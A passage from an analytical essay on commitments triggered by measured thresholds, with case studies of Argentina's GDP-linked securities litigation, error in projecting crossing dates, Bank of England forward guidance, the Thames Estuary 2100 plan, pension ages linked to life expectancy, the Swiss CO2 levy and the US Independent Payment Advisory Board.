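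The damage was greatest in towns just below a notch, whose exact populations the government most needed to know. Such towns have a strong incentive to cheat, while a town far from any notch gains little from a few invented residents, so its figures may stay reliable. Any trigger with a single threshold concentrates the temptation among those just short of it. The officials who counted the people of Illinois for statehood in 1818 were in much the same position.

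Some responses to a target leave the measure accurate. If a town passes the threshold by attracting families, its population figure is still correct, and the grant pays for services that those families will use. Problems arise when the number is easier to change than the thing it measures. Foremny and colleagues note that population is in theory the easiest variable for a government to verify, so the Spanish result is discouraging for indicators that are harder to check. Exposing the pattern also took records from many municipalities. A country waiting for one province to reach one threshold has no such comparison and would need an independent count to detect the same manipulation.

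### Argentina's change of base year

Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001. In 2005 it persuaded most of its creditors to exchange their old bonds, part of some $94 billion of debt, for new ones worth much less. Some creditors thought the government's forecasts of economic growth were too pessimistic. To make the exchange more attractive, the government included an extra security that would pay out only if the economy did well, as measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. The security was a conditional commitment between parties with different forecasts. Argentina issued more of these securities in 2010, and they run until 2035.

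The English Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina* (2024) describes the terms. A table gave a "base case" level of GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034. Argentina had to pay for a year if GDP was above that year's base case and had grown faster than the base case since the year before. Holders would share 5 per cent of the excess, up to a limit on total payments.

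Statisticians remove the effect of inflation from comparisons of output between years by valuing everything at the prices of one base year. As an economy changes, the old prices and categories describe it less well, so international guidance recommends a new base year every five to ten years. Changing the base year also changes the measured growth rate, sometimes by a lot. Argentina's economy grew by 6.76 per cent in 2008 at the prices of 1993, its old base year, but by 3.10 per cent at 2004 prices.

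In March 2014 Argentina's statistics institute, INDEC, published GDP for 2013 at 2004 prices and stopped using the 1993 series. The new series showed growth of 2.93 per cent, below the 3.22 per cent that the base case required for a payment. That December the government announced that it owed nothing.

The drafters had expected changes of base year and written a clause for them. The base case for each year had to be multiplied by GDP for "such" year at the new prices, divided by GDP for the same year at 1993 prices. Argentina said this meant a single adjustment, using the figures for 2012, the last year of the old series. That would raise every level in the table by the same proportion and leave the required growth rates unchanged. Four investment funds said the adjustment had to happen every year, using that year's figures.

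| For 2013 | Argentina's reading | The investors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment to the base case | Once, from the 2012 figures | Every year, from that year's figures |
| Growth required | 3.22% | About 1.38% |
| Growth at 2004 prices | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| Payment owed to all holders | None | About €1.3 billion |

The 1.38 per cent figure comes from Guillermo Nielsen, who led the debt restructuring as Argentina's finance secretary and said publicly in 2014 that the securities should pay. The investors' reading has a surprising consequence, which can be shown with a little algebra. Let B be the base case in the table, O be GDP at the old 1993 prices, and N be GDP at the new prices.

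1. The clause replaces B with B × N/O.
2. The test of level asks whether N is greater than B × N/O. Dividing both sides by N/O leaves the question whether O is greater than B.
3. The test of growth compares the growth of N with the growth of B × N/O. The growth of N appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the growth of O against the growth of B.

Neither test therefore uses the new series. However often Argentina changed its base year, the securities would pay only when GDP at 1993 prices met the original conditions. Nielsen's figure implies that growth at those prices was about 4.8 per cent in 2013, well above 3.22 per cent.

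Argentina objected that no sensible investor would want to depend on a picture of the economy that would be four decades old by the end of the commitment. It added that no statistical office had kept an obsolete series going for such a purpose, and that Argentina might have to pay during a recession. Its expert gave an example in which GDP fell by 10 per cent at 2004 prices while rising by 3.3 per cent at 1993 prices. The Court of Appeal gave the example little weight, because the two kinds of measurement had not differed by more than about three and a half points in any year since 1950. It accepted that Argentina's reading was a sensible arrangement and in some ways the better one. But the clause referred to "constant 1993 prices" and not to 2012, and the court thought the parties were bound by what they had written.

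The judges also thought investors might have wanted the old series because Argentina controlled the date of the change. It had already published figures for the first three quarters of 2013 at 1993 prices and had the data for the fourth. If it had waited one more year, it would have had to pay. On Argentina's reading, a debtor could save more than a billion euros by choosing when to update its statistics.

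This does not show that Argentina changed the series to avoid paying. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had been pressing for the change since 2011 because it believed that the outdated method overstated GDP, and the preparatory work had begun years before. The investors accused Argentina of bad faith, but the trial judge, Mr Justice Picken, did not need to decide the point. In the High Court's *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), he ruled for them on the wording alone and ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities* (2023). The Court of Appeal upheld his ruling in June 2024, and the UK Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. Argentina won a parallel case in New York at first instance, as MDZ's *Argentina perdió en Reino Unido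 y podría enfrentar embargos* reports.

The investors have since collected a €313 million guarantee that Argentina had lodged to appeal, and the London court has ordered the government to disclose assets that the investors might seize (La Nación's *La Justicia británica ordena a la Argentina revelar activos*). In March 2026 the investors' lawyers put the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion. Maza wrote in June 2026 that a settlement with other creditors had cleared the way for talks (*Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*).

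By then the parties had a new dispute about the old series. The court had ordered Argentina to produce GDP figures at 1993 prices for later years, using a method as close as possible to the one used from 2006 to 2012. Argentina published figures for 2014 to 2024. The investors complained that these figures started from a 2013 level 12.5 per cent below the one the court had found, according to their law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026). A lower starting point matters because GDP has to exceed the base case in absolute terms, however fast it grows. They have claimed a further €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022. The court had not ruled on this when they made the statement, and the figures are the investors' own.

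### Which remedies would have helped

Argentina's securities named the data series, the publisher and a method of adjustment, but the parties still spent years in court. The reference to 1993 prices did help, because without it the judges would have faced several reasonable ways of linking the two series and little basis for choosing between them. Belgium could have fixed the wording of its language question by law, together with a rule for classifying bilingual people. That would have made one census comparable with the next, though residents could still have answered with the consequences in mind. Definitions are easiest to agree on early, as happened with New Caledonia's referendum roll.

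A thirty-year commitment will probably last longer than the data series it depends on, so it needs a fallback. One option is to keep producing the old series, as the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested for GDP-linked securities in 2004. The Court of Appeal thought this would not be unduly difficult or expensive. The new claim against Argentina shows a weakness in this option. When a government produces a series only to calculate what it owes, nobody else uses the figures or has much reason to check them.

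The alternative is to move to the new series by a fixed formula. Drafters would have to specify which year links the two series, because the result depends on it. The Court of Appeal pointed out that 2004, 2012, 2013 or an average of several years could have been used. Drafters should also require the publisher to produce both series for perhaps two years before the new one counts. Argentina would then have had to use the 1993 series for 2013 and could not have gained by changing its statistics mid-year.

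An independent statistical body would have helped most in Spain, where the simplest fix is to stop municipalities from supplying the numbers that determine their own grants. It might have made less difference in Argentina. Investors had reason to be suspicious because INDEC came under the economy ministry, but independent statisticians would probably also have changed the base year and, as is normal, dropped the old series. In Western Sahara, the UN did the counting and had no stake in the result. Its neutrality could reassure the parties that its staff were applying the rules honestly, but it could not settle their disagreement over who was a Sahrawi.

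Arbitration can settle a disagreement about rules if the parties can wait. Almost ten years passed between Argentina's refusal to pay and the end of its appeals. That delay may be tolerable for a bond, but it would make a ruling useless in a dispute over an AI system's test score, because developers may release a more capable model within months. Arbitrators also struggle to decide thousands of individual cases. If the UN had heard 100 appeals every working day, the 79,000 that followed the first voter list would have taken more than three years. Obtaining binding rulings on a few typical applicants from each tribal grouping before the interviews began would have been quicker, although Morocco and Polisario might have refused to accept them.

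None of these remedies works if no count takes place, so drafters also need a default for that case. Belgium improvised one by extending the 1947 results. Flemish politicians had stopped any further losses but did not get back the three municipalities that had joined Brussels, so neither side gained everything from the missing census. Iraq's constitution had no default, so Kirkuk stayed outside the Kurdistan Region and opponents of a referendum only had to wait.

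A better default makes delay disadvantageous to whoever can cause it. Article 140 could have required the referendum to go ahead using the ordinary electoral roll if there was no census by the end of 2007. Arab and Turkmen leaders would then have had a reason to help complete the census, if they thought it would produce a fairer list. But the roll would have been a poor substitute, because Kirkuk's communities distrusted it so much that the province held no provincial election between 2005 and 2023.

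## Projecting the crossing date and allowing for lead time

Even an undisputed count gives only the present value of an indicator. Hiring Swedish-speaking doctors, agreeing the terms of a united Ireland or building a flood barrier takes years, so a party that waits for the threshold before starting will be late. To prepare in time, it needs an estimate of the crossing date, when the indicator will reach the threshold. For indicators that change slowly, this estimate is much less precise than the measurement might suggest.

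### From an error in the reading to an error in the date

Suppose a community makes up 44 per cent of a territory's population, its share rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, and a promise falls due when it reaches 50 per cent. Statisticians know the share to within 2 points.

1. The gap is 50 − 44 = 6 points. At 0.3 points a year, closing it takes 6/0.3 = 20 years.
2. If the true share is 46 per cent, the gap is 4 points and closing it takes about 13 years. If the true share is 42 per cent, it takes about 27.
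3. An error of e points in the reading therefore moves the crossing date by e/g years, where g is the yearly rate of change. Here that is 2/0.3, or about 7 years either way.

The uncertainty is large because g is small. If the share rose by 3 points a year, the same 2-point error would move the date by only eight months. In Northern Ireland, the gap between the polling average and the latest single poll is seven points, or about six years of change at the recent pace. For a quantity that keeps doubling, a reading of half the true value makes the projected date one doubling time too late, which is only months for some measures of AI ability.

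The rate is uncertain too. If it could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, closing a 6-point gap takes between 15 and 30 years. The range is lopsided because a slower rate delays the crossing by more than an equally faster rate brings it forward. A small error of u in the rate g moves the date by about u/g of the time remaining. If the errors in the reading and the rate are independent, their combined effect on the date is the square root of the sum of the squares of their separate effects. The table uses an error of 2 points in the reading and 0.1 points a year in the rate.

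| Gap to the threshold | Expected wait | Effect of the reading's error | Effect of the rate's error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 40 years | 6.7 years | 13.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 6 points | 20 years | 6.7 years | 6.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 1.5 points | 5 years | 6.7 years | 1.7 years | 6.9 years |

The rate matters less as the reading nears the threshold, but the effect of the reading's error stays the same. In the last row, the best estimate is that the crossing is five years away, but the share may already have passed 50 per cent. At that stage, only a better count would help.

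### When to start preparing

The lead time, L, is the time needed to prepare and carry out the consequence. If preparation starts today, the indicator will have moved from its present value X to about X + gL by the time everything is ready. To avoid being late, the responsible party should start when

X + gL + m ≥ T

where T is the threshold and m is a margin for error. The same rule gives a starting level, T − gL − m. With a lead time of ten years and a margin of 2 points, preparation for the 50 per cent threshold should start at 50 − 3 − 2 = 45 per cent. The community at 44 per cent would reach that in a little over three years. With a lead time of twenty years, the starting level is 42 per cent, and the work should have begun almost seven years ago.

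The size of the margin should depend on the loss from each mistake. Suppose each year of starting too early causes a loss of a, and each year of starting too late causes a loss of b. The expected loss is lowest when the chance of being late is a/(a + b). If b is nine times a, the planners should accept a 10 per cent chance of being late, which requires a margin of 1.28 standard errors, or about 2.6 points if the standard error is 2. If the two losses are equal, no margin is needed.

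Preparation can usually start in stages. Surveys and draft laws are cheap and can begin early, while construction can wait until the crossing date is clearer. Each stage then has its own lead time and is triggered at its own level of the measurement.

### How accurate population projections have been

Demographers have an advantage over most forecasters, since most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born. Even so, *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a study by a panel of the U.S. National Research Council, found substantial errors in international agencies' past projections. For individual countries, the projections missed the total population by an average of 4.8 per cent after five years and 17 per cent after thirty. They were much more accurate for the world as a whole, because errors in different countries partly cancelled out.

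Those percentages translate into large errors in the crossing date. In a country growing by 1 per cent a year, a population 4.8 per cent off the projection reaches any given level almost five years early or late. A 17 per cent error shifts the date by about 16 years, or about 8 if the country grows by 2 per cent a year.

It is probably harder to predict when a single province or town will cross a threshold, since a new factory or a wave of migration can change a small population quickly. If the threshold is a community's share of the population, a baby boom in every community changes little, but emigration from one of them shifts the shares. Demographers also find migration the hardest part of a projection to get right.

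Fast growth makes the date easier to predict. Daniel Pope Cook argued that Illinois was certain to reach 60,000 people, and it soon did. Its population was about 55,000 in the 1820 census and about 157,000 in the 1830 census. The 1818 count was probably some 4,000 too high, but the territory was adding about 8,000 people a year, so the error equaled only six months of growth.

### The Bank of England's 7 per cent

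In August 2013 the Bank of England wanted to reassure households and businesses that borrowing would stay cheap while the economy recovered from the financial crisis. The Bank's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) set out a new commitment by the Monetary Policy Committee, which decides Bank Rate, the main British interest rate. The Committee did not intend to raise the rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment had fallen to 7 per cent. According to the Bank's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2013), the unemployment measure was the headline rate in the Labour Force Survey, an official survey of households.

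Reaching 7 per cent would oblige the Committee only to reconsider. Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes that the Bank stressed the figure was no "trigger", meaning that a rise would not follow automatically. The level also left some room for error. Central Banking's *Turning forward guidance into 20:20 vision* reports that the Committee thought 7 per cent was about half a point above the equilibrium rate, roughly the level below which a shortage of workers would start to push up inflation, though it admitted that this estimate was uncertain.

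In its August *Inflation Report*, the Bank of England (2013) judged that the economy was still growing too slowly to use much of its idle capacity. Unemployment was then 7.8 per cent, and the Bank's central projection was that it would not fall to 7 per cent until about the middle of 2016. But unemployment averaged 6.9 per cent in the three months to February 2014, more than two years earlier than projected.

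The Bank expected unemployment to fall by 0.8 points in about three years, or 0.27 points a year. The survey's margin of error was around 0.3 points. In the crossing-date formula, an error of that size moves the projected date by about one year at the expected pace, so a bad reading could not explain the whole miss. Unemployment actually fell at about 1.2 points a year, more than four times as fast as expected. Growth had picked up while output per worker stayed weak, so employers needed more staff than the Bank had expected.

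The Bank changed its guidance in February 2014, before the official figures had reached 7 per cent. It replaced the single threshold with a broader judgement about spare capacity, based on many indicators, and said that any increases in interest rates would be gradual. It then kept Bank Rate at 0.5 per cent until August 2016, when it cut it to 0.25 per cent after the Brexit referendum. The first increase, in November 2017, only reversed that cut.

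The error did little direct harm because reaching the threshold led only to a review. If the commitment had required a rate rise at 7 per cent, the Bank would have had to tighten policy in 2014, when it judged that the economy still had room to grow. Unemployment later fell close to 5 per cent without much pressure on wages, so the estimate of the equilibrium rate was probably too high as well. But a threshold that leads only to a review also gives people less information about future policy. Borrowers who used the projection to plan for low rates until 2016 were right, though they had lost the protection of the 7 per cent rule in 2014.

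### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The gates close when a high tide would otherwise spill over the walls upstream. As sea level rises, London will need higher walls and eventually a better barrier, but nobody knows exactly when. In 2012, the British government approved the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for these works.

The plan commits the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, and its partners to a sequence of works. The Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, explains that the height the defences must reach in each phase stays the same and only the deadlines change. The Agency follows ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and the use of the barrier. It checks them every five years and reconsiders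 the whole plan every ten.

One especially clear threshold is that the barrier should close no more than 50 times a year on average. More closures would leave too little time for maintenance and make a failure more likely. Raising the walls upstream reduces the number of closures by allowing the gates to stay open on more high tides.

The count of closures is a poor early warning because it depends heavily on the weather and on tidal cycles that last many years. Up to mid-2020, only three years had more than ten barrier closures, but one of them, 2013–14, had 50. Anyone acting on that year's count alone would have declared the limit reached. At the first five-year review, the Environment Agency found no trend in closures and did not change the plan's dates. The ten-year review still found no statistically significant increase.

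Yet the Agency then brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. The case study *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by James Brand of the Agency and Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton, describes the computer model used to project future closures. The model simulates many possible futures with different combinations of sea level, tides, storm surges, river flow and forecasting accuracy, then gives the lowest, average and highest number of closures to expect each year. These results, including the years in which tidal cycles peak, led the Agency to choose the earlier date.

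The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists this and the other changes.

| Action | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

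The date for choosing the barrier's future moved for a different reason, which was that the Agency expected the work to take longer. It still expected to need the new system by 2070, but it now allowed thirty years instead of twenty to plan, approve and build it. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from five years to between ten and fifteen. Revised estimates like these can move a deadline a long way even when the river has not changed.

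Correcting the starting point has a similar effect. Tide gauges at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, show that the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, a 5-centimetre correction to the present water level moves the projected crossing date by about fourteen years. In 2021 the Environment Agency had new estimates of two such levels. Its estimate for ordinary high tides was higher than before, which pointed to earlier work upstream, while its estimate for extreme storm tides was lower, which might allow later work downstream.

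The choice of projection matters even more for the distant deadlines. The original plan assumed 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. The Agency now plans for the highest of the official British scenarios, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. That averages about 10 millimetres a year, almost three times the rate measured since 1990. The measured rate is still close to both projections so far, because most of the projected acceleration is yet to come. Gauge readings cannot yet show which projection is right, and it may be too late to start building by the time they can.

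The dates may have to move again. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates were closing more often than expected. A new barrier could cost at least £20 billion and take up to thirty years to build. Publicly, the Agency said only that it was assessing the options. If the officials are right and the work takes thirty years, construction would have to start between 2020 and 2030, so a choice in 2040 would be at least ten years late. The same report put expected closures at 50 a year in 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for the upstream walls.

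The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says that the plan's timing may change after future reviews. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier's extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long-term flood plans* points out that higher walls upstream would allow the barrier to close less often and last longer. Raising them early might therefore allow more time for the larger project.

### Measured values and forecasts as triggers

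If the Agency had promised to act only when average closures reached 50, almost anyone could have checked whether the condition was met, but the Agency would have started at least a decade too late. A measured trigger is safe only if the promised action takes little time, or if the drafters set the threshold low enough to cover the lead time. Setting that threshold requires a forecast, because someone has to assume how fast the indicator will change. If it changes faster than assumed, as British unemployment did when it fell in 2013, the threshold leaves too little time to act.

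With a forecast trigger, the commitment falls due when someone predicts that the indicator will cross the threshold. This can allow enough time, but it gives the forecaster a lot of power. In the example of the growing community, 0.2 and 0.4 points a year were both plausible rates. A forecaster who wanted delay could use 0.2 and announce a crossing in thirty years, while one who wanted action could use 0.4 and announce it in fifteen. Neither would have to falsify anything, and it might take ten years or more to discover which was wrong.

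The Bank of England used both kinds of trigger in the same commitment. The 7 per cent threshold depended on a published figure. The guidance would also lapse under any of three "knockouts", which the OBR's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013) summarises. One applied if inflation in 18 to 24 months' time was more likely than not to be 2.5 per cent or higher. The others concerned the public's expectations of inflation and the stability of the financial system.

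Using a forecast for inflation made sense because a change in interest rates takes a year or two to have its full effect on prices, so a committee that waited for measured inflation to rise would respond too late. But the Committee judged its own forecast, so it could end its own promise. It had also not said what it would do after a knockout. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) says there was "no presumption" that one would lead to an immediate rise in rates. That December, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, compared its own projections with the Bank's conditions. This gave the public a second opinion, but the OBR could not activate a knockout.

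Drafters can reduce the problem by having a forecast trigger the preparation and a measurement trigger the consequence. For example, a rule could require a council to train staff when a forecast shows that the town will soon be bilingual, but require it to serve people in both languages only after the official count confirms this. If the forecast proves wrong, the council will have wasted some training but won't have changed anybody's rights.

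This division works less well when preparation is most of the cost. Nobody would spend £20 billion on a barrier and then wait for a measurement before using it, so in practice the decision depends on the forecast. The drafters can still limit the forecaster's freedom by fixing the method in advance, requiring a range of dates instead of a single one, and having a body with no stake in the result make the projection. They should also require that body to publish how its earlier forecasts turned out. That record will be hard to interpret where a forecast prompts successful action. If the Agency raises the upstream walls in time, closures may never reach 50 a year, and critics could say the walls were unnecessary.

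## Whether the promise is kept once the condition is met

A party that has forecast the crossing date and prepared in time can still decide not to act. By then the promise may be decades old, and the people who must carry it out may not be the ones who made it. Governments have faced this choice over pension ages, a Swiss tax on heating fuel and an American limit on health spending.

### Pension ages linked to life expectancy

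When people live longer, a state pension costs more unless they start drawing it later. Raising the pension age is unpopular, so some parliaments have passed laws that tie it to life expectancy. According to the OECD's *Recent pension reforms*, nine of its 38 member countries have such a link: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. Norway is preparing one.

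Denmark's link between pension age and life expectancy comes from a 2006 welfare agreement. In an answer to the Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a ministry explained that the aim was for a 60-year-old to expect 14½ years on a pension. If people of 60 can expect to live to 84½, the pension age should be about 70, and each further year of life expectancy adds a year of work.

The Dutch link is weaker than the Danish one, adding eight months of work for each extra year of life instead of a full year. This two-thirds share roughly preserves the balance between work and retirement. Someone who works from 20 to 67 and lives for another 21 years already spends 69 per cent of those 68 years at work.

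The two countries also differ in who must act. In the Netherlands, the national statistics office forecasts life expectancy, and a minister applies the rule and announces the result at least five years ahead. 1848's *Vaststelling AOW-gerechtigde leeftijd 2032 en zevende AOW-monitor* (2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 the minister set the pension age for 2032 at 67 years and three months, the same as for 2028. People turning 65 in 2032 can expect to live another 21 years and 29 days, only slightly longer than people turning 65 a year earlier, according to Hart van Nederland's *AOW-leeftijd blijft voorlopig ongewijzigd* (2026). In Denmark, parliament must approve each rise. It considers the age every five years, and a change takes effect 15 years later. In May 2025 it approved a pension age of 70 from 2040, by 81 votes to 21 according to El Cronista's *Confirmado| Este Gobierno aumenta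 la edad de jubilación a los 70 años*.

| Country | Pension age now | Projected for people who started work in 2024 | What politicians did with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 67 | 74 | Approved each rise; may weaken the link after 2040 |
| Netherlands | 67 | 70 | Weakened it in 2019; dropped a plan to restore it in 2026 |
| Italy | 67 | 70 | Kept it, but extended several early-retirement schemes |
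| Slovakia | 63 (in 2023) | 69 | Abolished it in 2019, then restored it |

The projections assume that every future government will leave the link alone, which the last column makes doubtful. Slovakia's parliament replaced its link with a maximum age of 64, which it wrote into the constitution. It removed that limit the following year and later brought back the link. It has since tied early retirement to life expectancy too, so people starting work now will need about 46 years of contributions to retire early, compared with 40 before. (The figure of 69 in the table follows from the OECD's account of this rule, which sets the required career at the pension age minus 23 years.)

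Italy has avoided some of the effect of its pension-age rule without changing the rule. One temporary scheme let people retire at 62 after 41 years of contributions, though on less generous terms. Exceptions like this are easier to pass than a repeal, and anyone checking only the official pension age would miss them.

The Netherlands used to raise its pension age by a full year for each extra year of life expectancy. In 2019 the government, employers and trade unions agreed to raise it by two-thirds of a year instead. In early 2026 a new coalition proposed returning to the full year from 2033. EW Magazine's *De AOW-leeftijd gaat sneller omhoog. Hoe erg is dat?* (2026) put the saving at more than €2.5 billion a year and reported that people in their thirties would have to wait two and a half years longer for their pensions. Metro's *Veertigers opgelet* (2026) cites a newspaper's calculation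 that the pension age would have reached 70 in 2054 instead of 2069. The chairman of one union federation said the plan threatened to destroy the 2019 agreement.

By June the cabinet had given way to the opposition and the unions, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kabinet zint niet op alternatief voor AOW-plan, zegt Vijlbrief* (2026). The cabinet lacked a majority in parliament and needed the votes of PRO, the largest opposition party in both houses. In September it dropped most of its planned social security savings from the budget (Hart van Nederland's *Kabinet schrapt deel bezuinigingen* (2026)). The promise the unions defended had replaced a stricter one. Future taxpayers, who would have gained from the stricter link, were not represented in the 2019 negotiations.

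Danish politicians have been uneasy about their link as well. Around the time of the 2025 vote, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen said that politicians could not keep telling people to work another year. A government commission had already proposed halving the link after 2040. Under that proposal, people who were then 18 would retire at 72½ instead of 74½, according to the employment ministry's (Beskæftigelsesministeriet) handout, *En troværdig og fremtidssikret levetidsindeksering af folkepensionsalderen*. The trade union confederation FH supports the change. In its factsheet, *Folkepensionsalderen skal stige mindre* (2024), FH admits that it would cut a long-run budget surplus of 1.3 per cent of GDP by 0.9 points, but notes that the costs would not begin until about 2045.

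Even so, six parties reconfirmed the link in August 2026, in what the finance ministry called a political settlement, or *forlig* (Bonde, *Regeringen og blå partier genbekræfter forlig om pensionsalder*, B.T., 2026). By Danish convention, parties to a *forlig* change it only with each other's consent. During that year's talks on forming a government, two opposition parties had accused the Social Democrats of refusing to recognise the Moderates as a member of the 2006 agreement. The Social Democrats promised to admit the Moderates once there was a government (Bonde, 2026). The dispute suggests that membership gives a party power over the pension age.

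Slower gains in life expectancy have made all these links easier to keep. Across the OECD, life expectancy at 65 rose by about 1.5 years a decade from the mid-1990s to the early 2010s, but has risen by less than 0.9 years a decade since. If life expectancy rises by one year a decade, as projected, the Dutch pension age would rise by three months about every 3.75 years. A fixed timetable drawn up in 2005 would probably have required larger increases.

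### The Swiss CO2 levy

Switzerland has taxed the carbon dioxide from heating oil, natural gas and other heating fuels since 2008. The government published a list of increases in advance, each taking effect only if emissions had not fallen far enough. The Federal Office for the Environment says the purpose was to give businesses and households some certainty when planning investments.

The conditions are in droit-bilingue.ch's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012). The levy began at 12 francs a tonne, reached 36 francs by 2010, and then rose four more times.

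| Date of increase | Condition: emissions as a share of the 1990 level | Rate set for that case | Rate that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2014 | Above 79% in 2012 | 60 francs | 60 francs |
| 1 January 2016 | Above 76% in 2014 | 72 francs | |
| | Above 78% in 2014 | 84 francs | 84 francs |
| 1 January 2018 | Above 73% in 2016 | 96 francs | 96 francs |
| | Above 76% in 2016 | 120 francs | |
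| 1 January 2022 | Above 67% in 2020 | 120 francs | 120 francs |

In 2016 and 2018, the size of the increase depended on how far the target was missed. This limits the damage from a measurement error, because a reading slightly over the lower threshold triggers only the smaller increase. The two years between the measurement and the new rate also gave people time to adjust.

The last increase is the most revealing. Before a 2021 referendum on the government's stronger climate law, VATupdate's *Proposed environmental tax measures increased CO2 tax levy* (2021) warned businesses that they could face a higher levy if voters approved the law. On 13 June, 51.6 per cent of voters rejected it.

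The levy rose despite the referendum. In July the environment office reported that emissions from heating fuels in 2020 had been 31 per cent below the 1990 level, short of the required 33 per cent. They had fallen only slightly despite a mild winter (Swissinfo, *Swiss narrowly miss CO2 emission targets*). Under the existing rule, the rate therefore went from 96 to 120 francs at the start of 2022, an increase of 25 per cent (Enerdata). Le News' *Swiss CO2 taxes to rise in 2022* (2021) reported this less than four weeks after the referendum. The government probably could not have won a new vote for such an increase that summer, but the existing rule did not require one.

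The rule could not raise the levy above 120 francs, the maximum under the existing law. The rejected law would have raised that maximum to 210 francs, and the levy has stayed at 120 since. An automatic rule can still take effect after a hostile vote, but only within the limits an earlier parliament set.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

In 2010 the US Congress created a board to restrain spending on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Lawmakers had often promised to control this spending and then backed down when doctors and hospitals objected. The new law was meant to make cuts happen unless Congress replaced them.

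The process had three steps, set out in the statute (Government Publishing Office's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011)) and in the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)*:

1. Each year from 2013, Medicare's chief actuary compared projected growth in spending per patient, averaged over five years, with a target.
2. If the projection was above the target, the board had to propose savings during the following year.
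3. The health secretary then had to carry out the proposals unless Congress passed a law of its own.

Until 2017 the target was the average of general inflation and medical price inflation. For example, if general prices were expected to rise by 2 per cent a year and medical prices by 4 per cent, projected growth of more than 3 per cent would trigger cuts. From 2018 the target was to be growth in GDP per person plus one percentage point.

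The projection stayed below the target in all five yearly tests from 2013 to 2017. The last test covered spending in 2019. Mondaq's *No IPAB Medicare cuts triggered for 2019, CMS actuary rules* describes the mechanism as deeply unpopular even though it had never been triggered. No president appointed any of the board's 15 members. The empty board would not have stopped the cuts, because the law required the health secretary to draft them if the board did not.

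Congress abolished the board in a budget law of 9 February 2018, less than three months before the next test was due. Members of both parties and almost every medical organisation supported abolition, according to AJMC's *Goodbye IPAB* (2018). The anaesthetists' professional society, the ASA (2018), objected that hospitals were exempt from the board's cuts until 2020, so physicians would have borne a disproportionate share.

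The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the repeal would cost $17.5 billion over ten years (AAPC's *New budget law axes super MedPAC board*). The office must have thought there was a real chance of cuts within the decade, since otherwise the repeal would have cost nothing. But the sum was only about a quarter of one per cent of Medicare's spending. Congress could remove the promise before it was triggered, when nobody was yet receiving savings they could miss.

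### What makes a trigger bind

Automatic action helps mainly against delay and deadlock. The Swiss government raised its levy without assembling a new majority, and a Dutch minister raises the pension age by notice. Governments seem to value this. The OECD's *Old-age pensions*, based on a 2026 survey, found many of them introducing mechanisms that adjust pensions without new legislation. Automatic action gives little protection against opponents who can pass a law, as the American board's fate shows. Denmark's record suggests that a commitment can survive a required vote, at least when the rise in the pension age is 15 years away and most parties have already agreed to it.

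Small steps give opponents less to object to. Burning a litre of heating oil produces 2.65 kilograms of CO2, so the 2022 increase of 24 francs a tonne added about 6 centimes to the price of a litre. A household burning 2,000 litres a year paid about 127 francs more and got part of this back, because the Federal Office for the Environment returns two-thirds of the revenue to the public and to businesses. Doctors, by contrast, could not know how large the American board's cuts would be and had reason to prepare for the worst. This is consistent with Powell's finding that bargaining fails when power shifts too much at once. But people can add up small steps, as Dutch unions did when they objected to the total effect on a 35-year-old rather than to the first three months.

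A promise is also safer if those who benefit from it can enforce it. Investors who held Argentina's growth-linked securities sued and won. The beneficiaries of a pension link or a spending limit are mostly future taxpayers, who have no contract and may still be children. Dutch unions didn't need a court because the cabinet wanted the votes of their allies in parliament. Of the five supports, this one probably explains the most about whether promises are kept. In the American case, only the losers were organised, and the promise disappeared without being tested.

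Making a promise legally hard to repeal has protected it less than one might expect. Under the American law, Congress could discontinue the board only through a special resolution passed by three-fifths of each house by August 2017. Congress missed that deadline and abolished the board six months later by ordinary legislation. Slovakia's constitutional limit on the pension age lasted less than two years. Entrenchment worked better in Papua New Guinea, where parliament could not cancel the Bougainville referendum without the consent of Bougainville's legislature. The Danish *forlig* has no such legal force, but changing it also requires the consent of others who want the promise kept. The need for that consent seems to matter more than whether the promise is in a constitution, a statute or a press release.

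An escape clause can save a rule from repeal if using the clause causes the right amount of political trouble. Suppose that keeping a promise causes a government 10 units of political trouble in a normal year and 40 in a bad one, while repealing the rule would cause 30.

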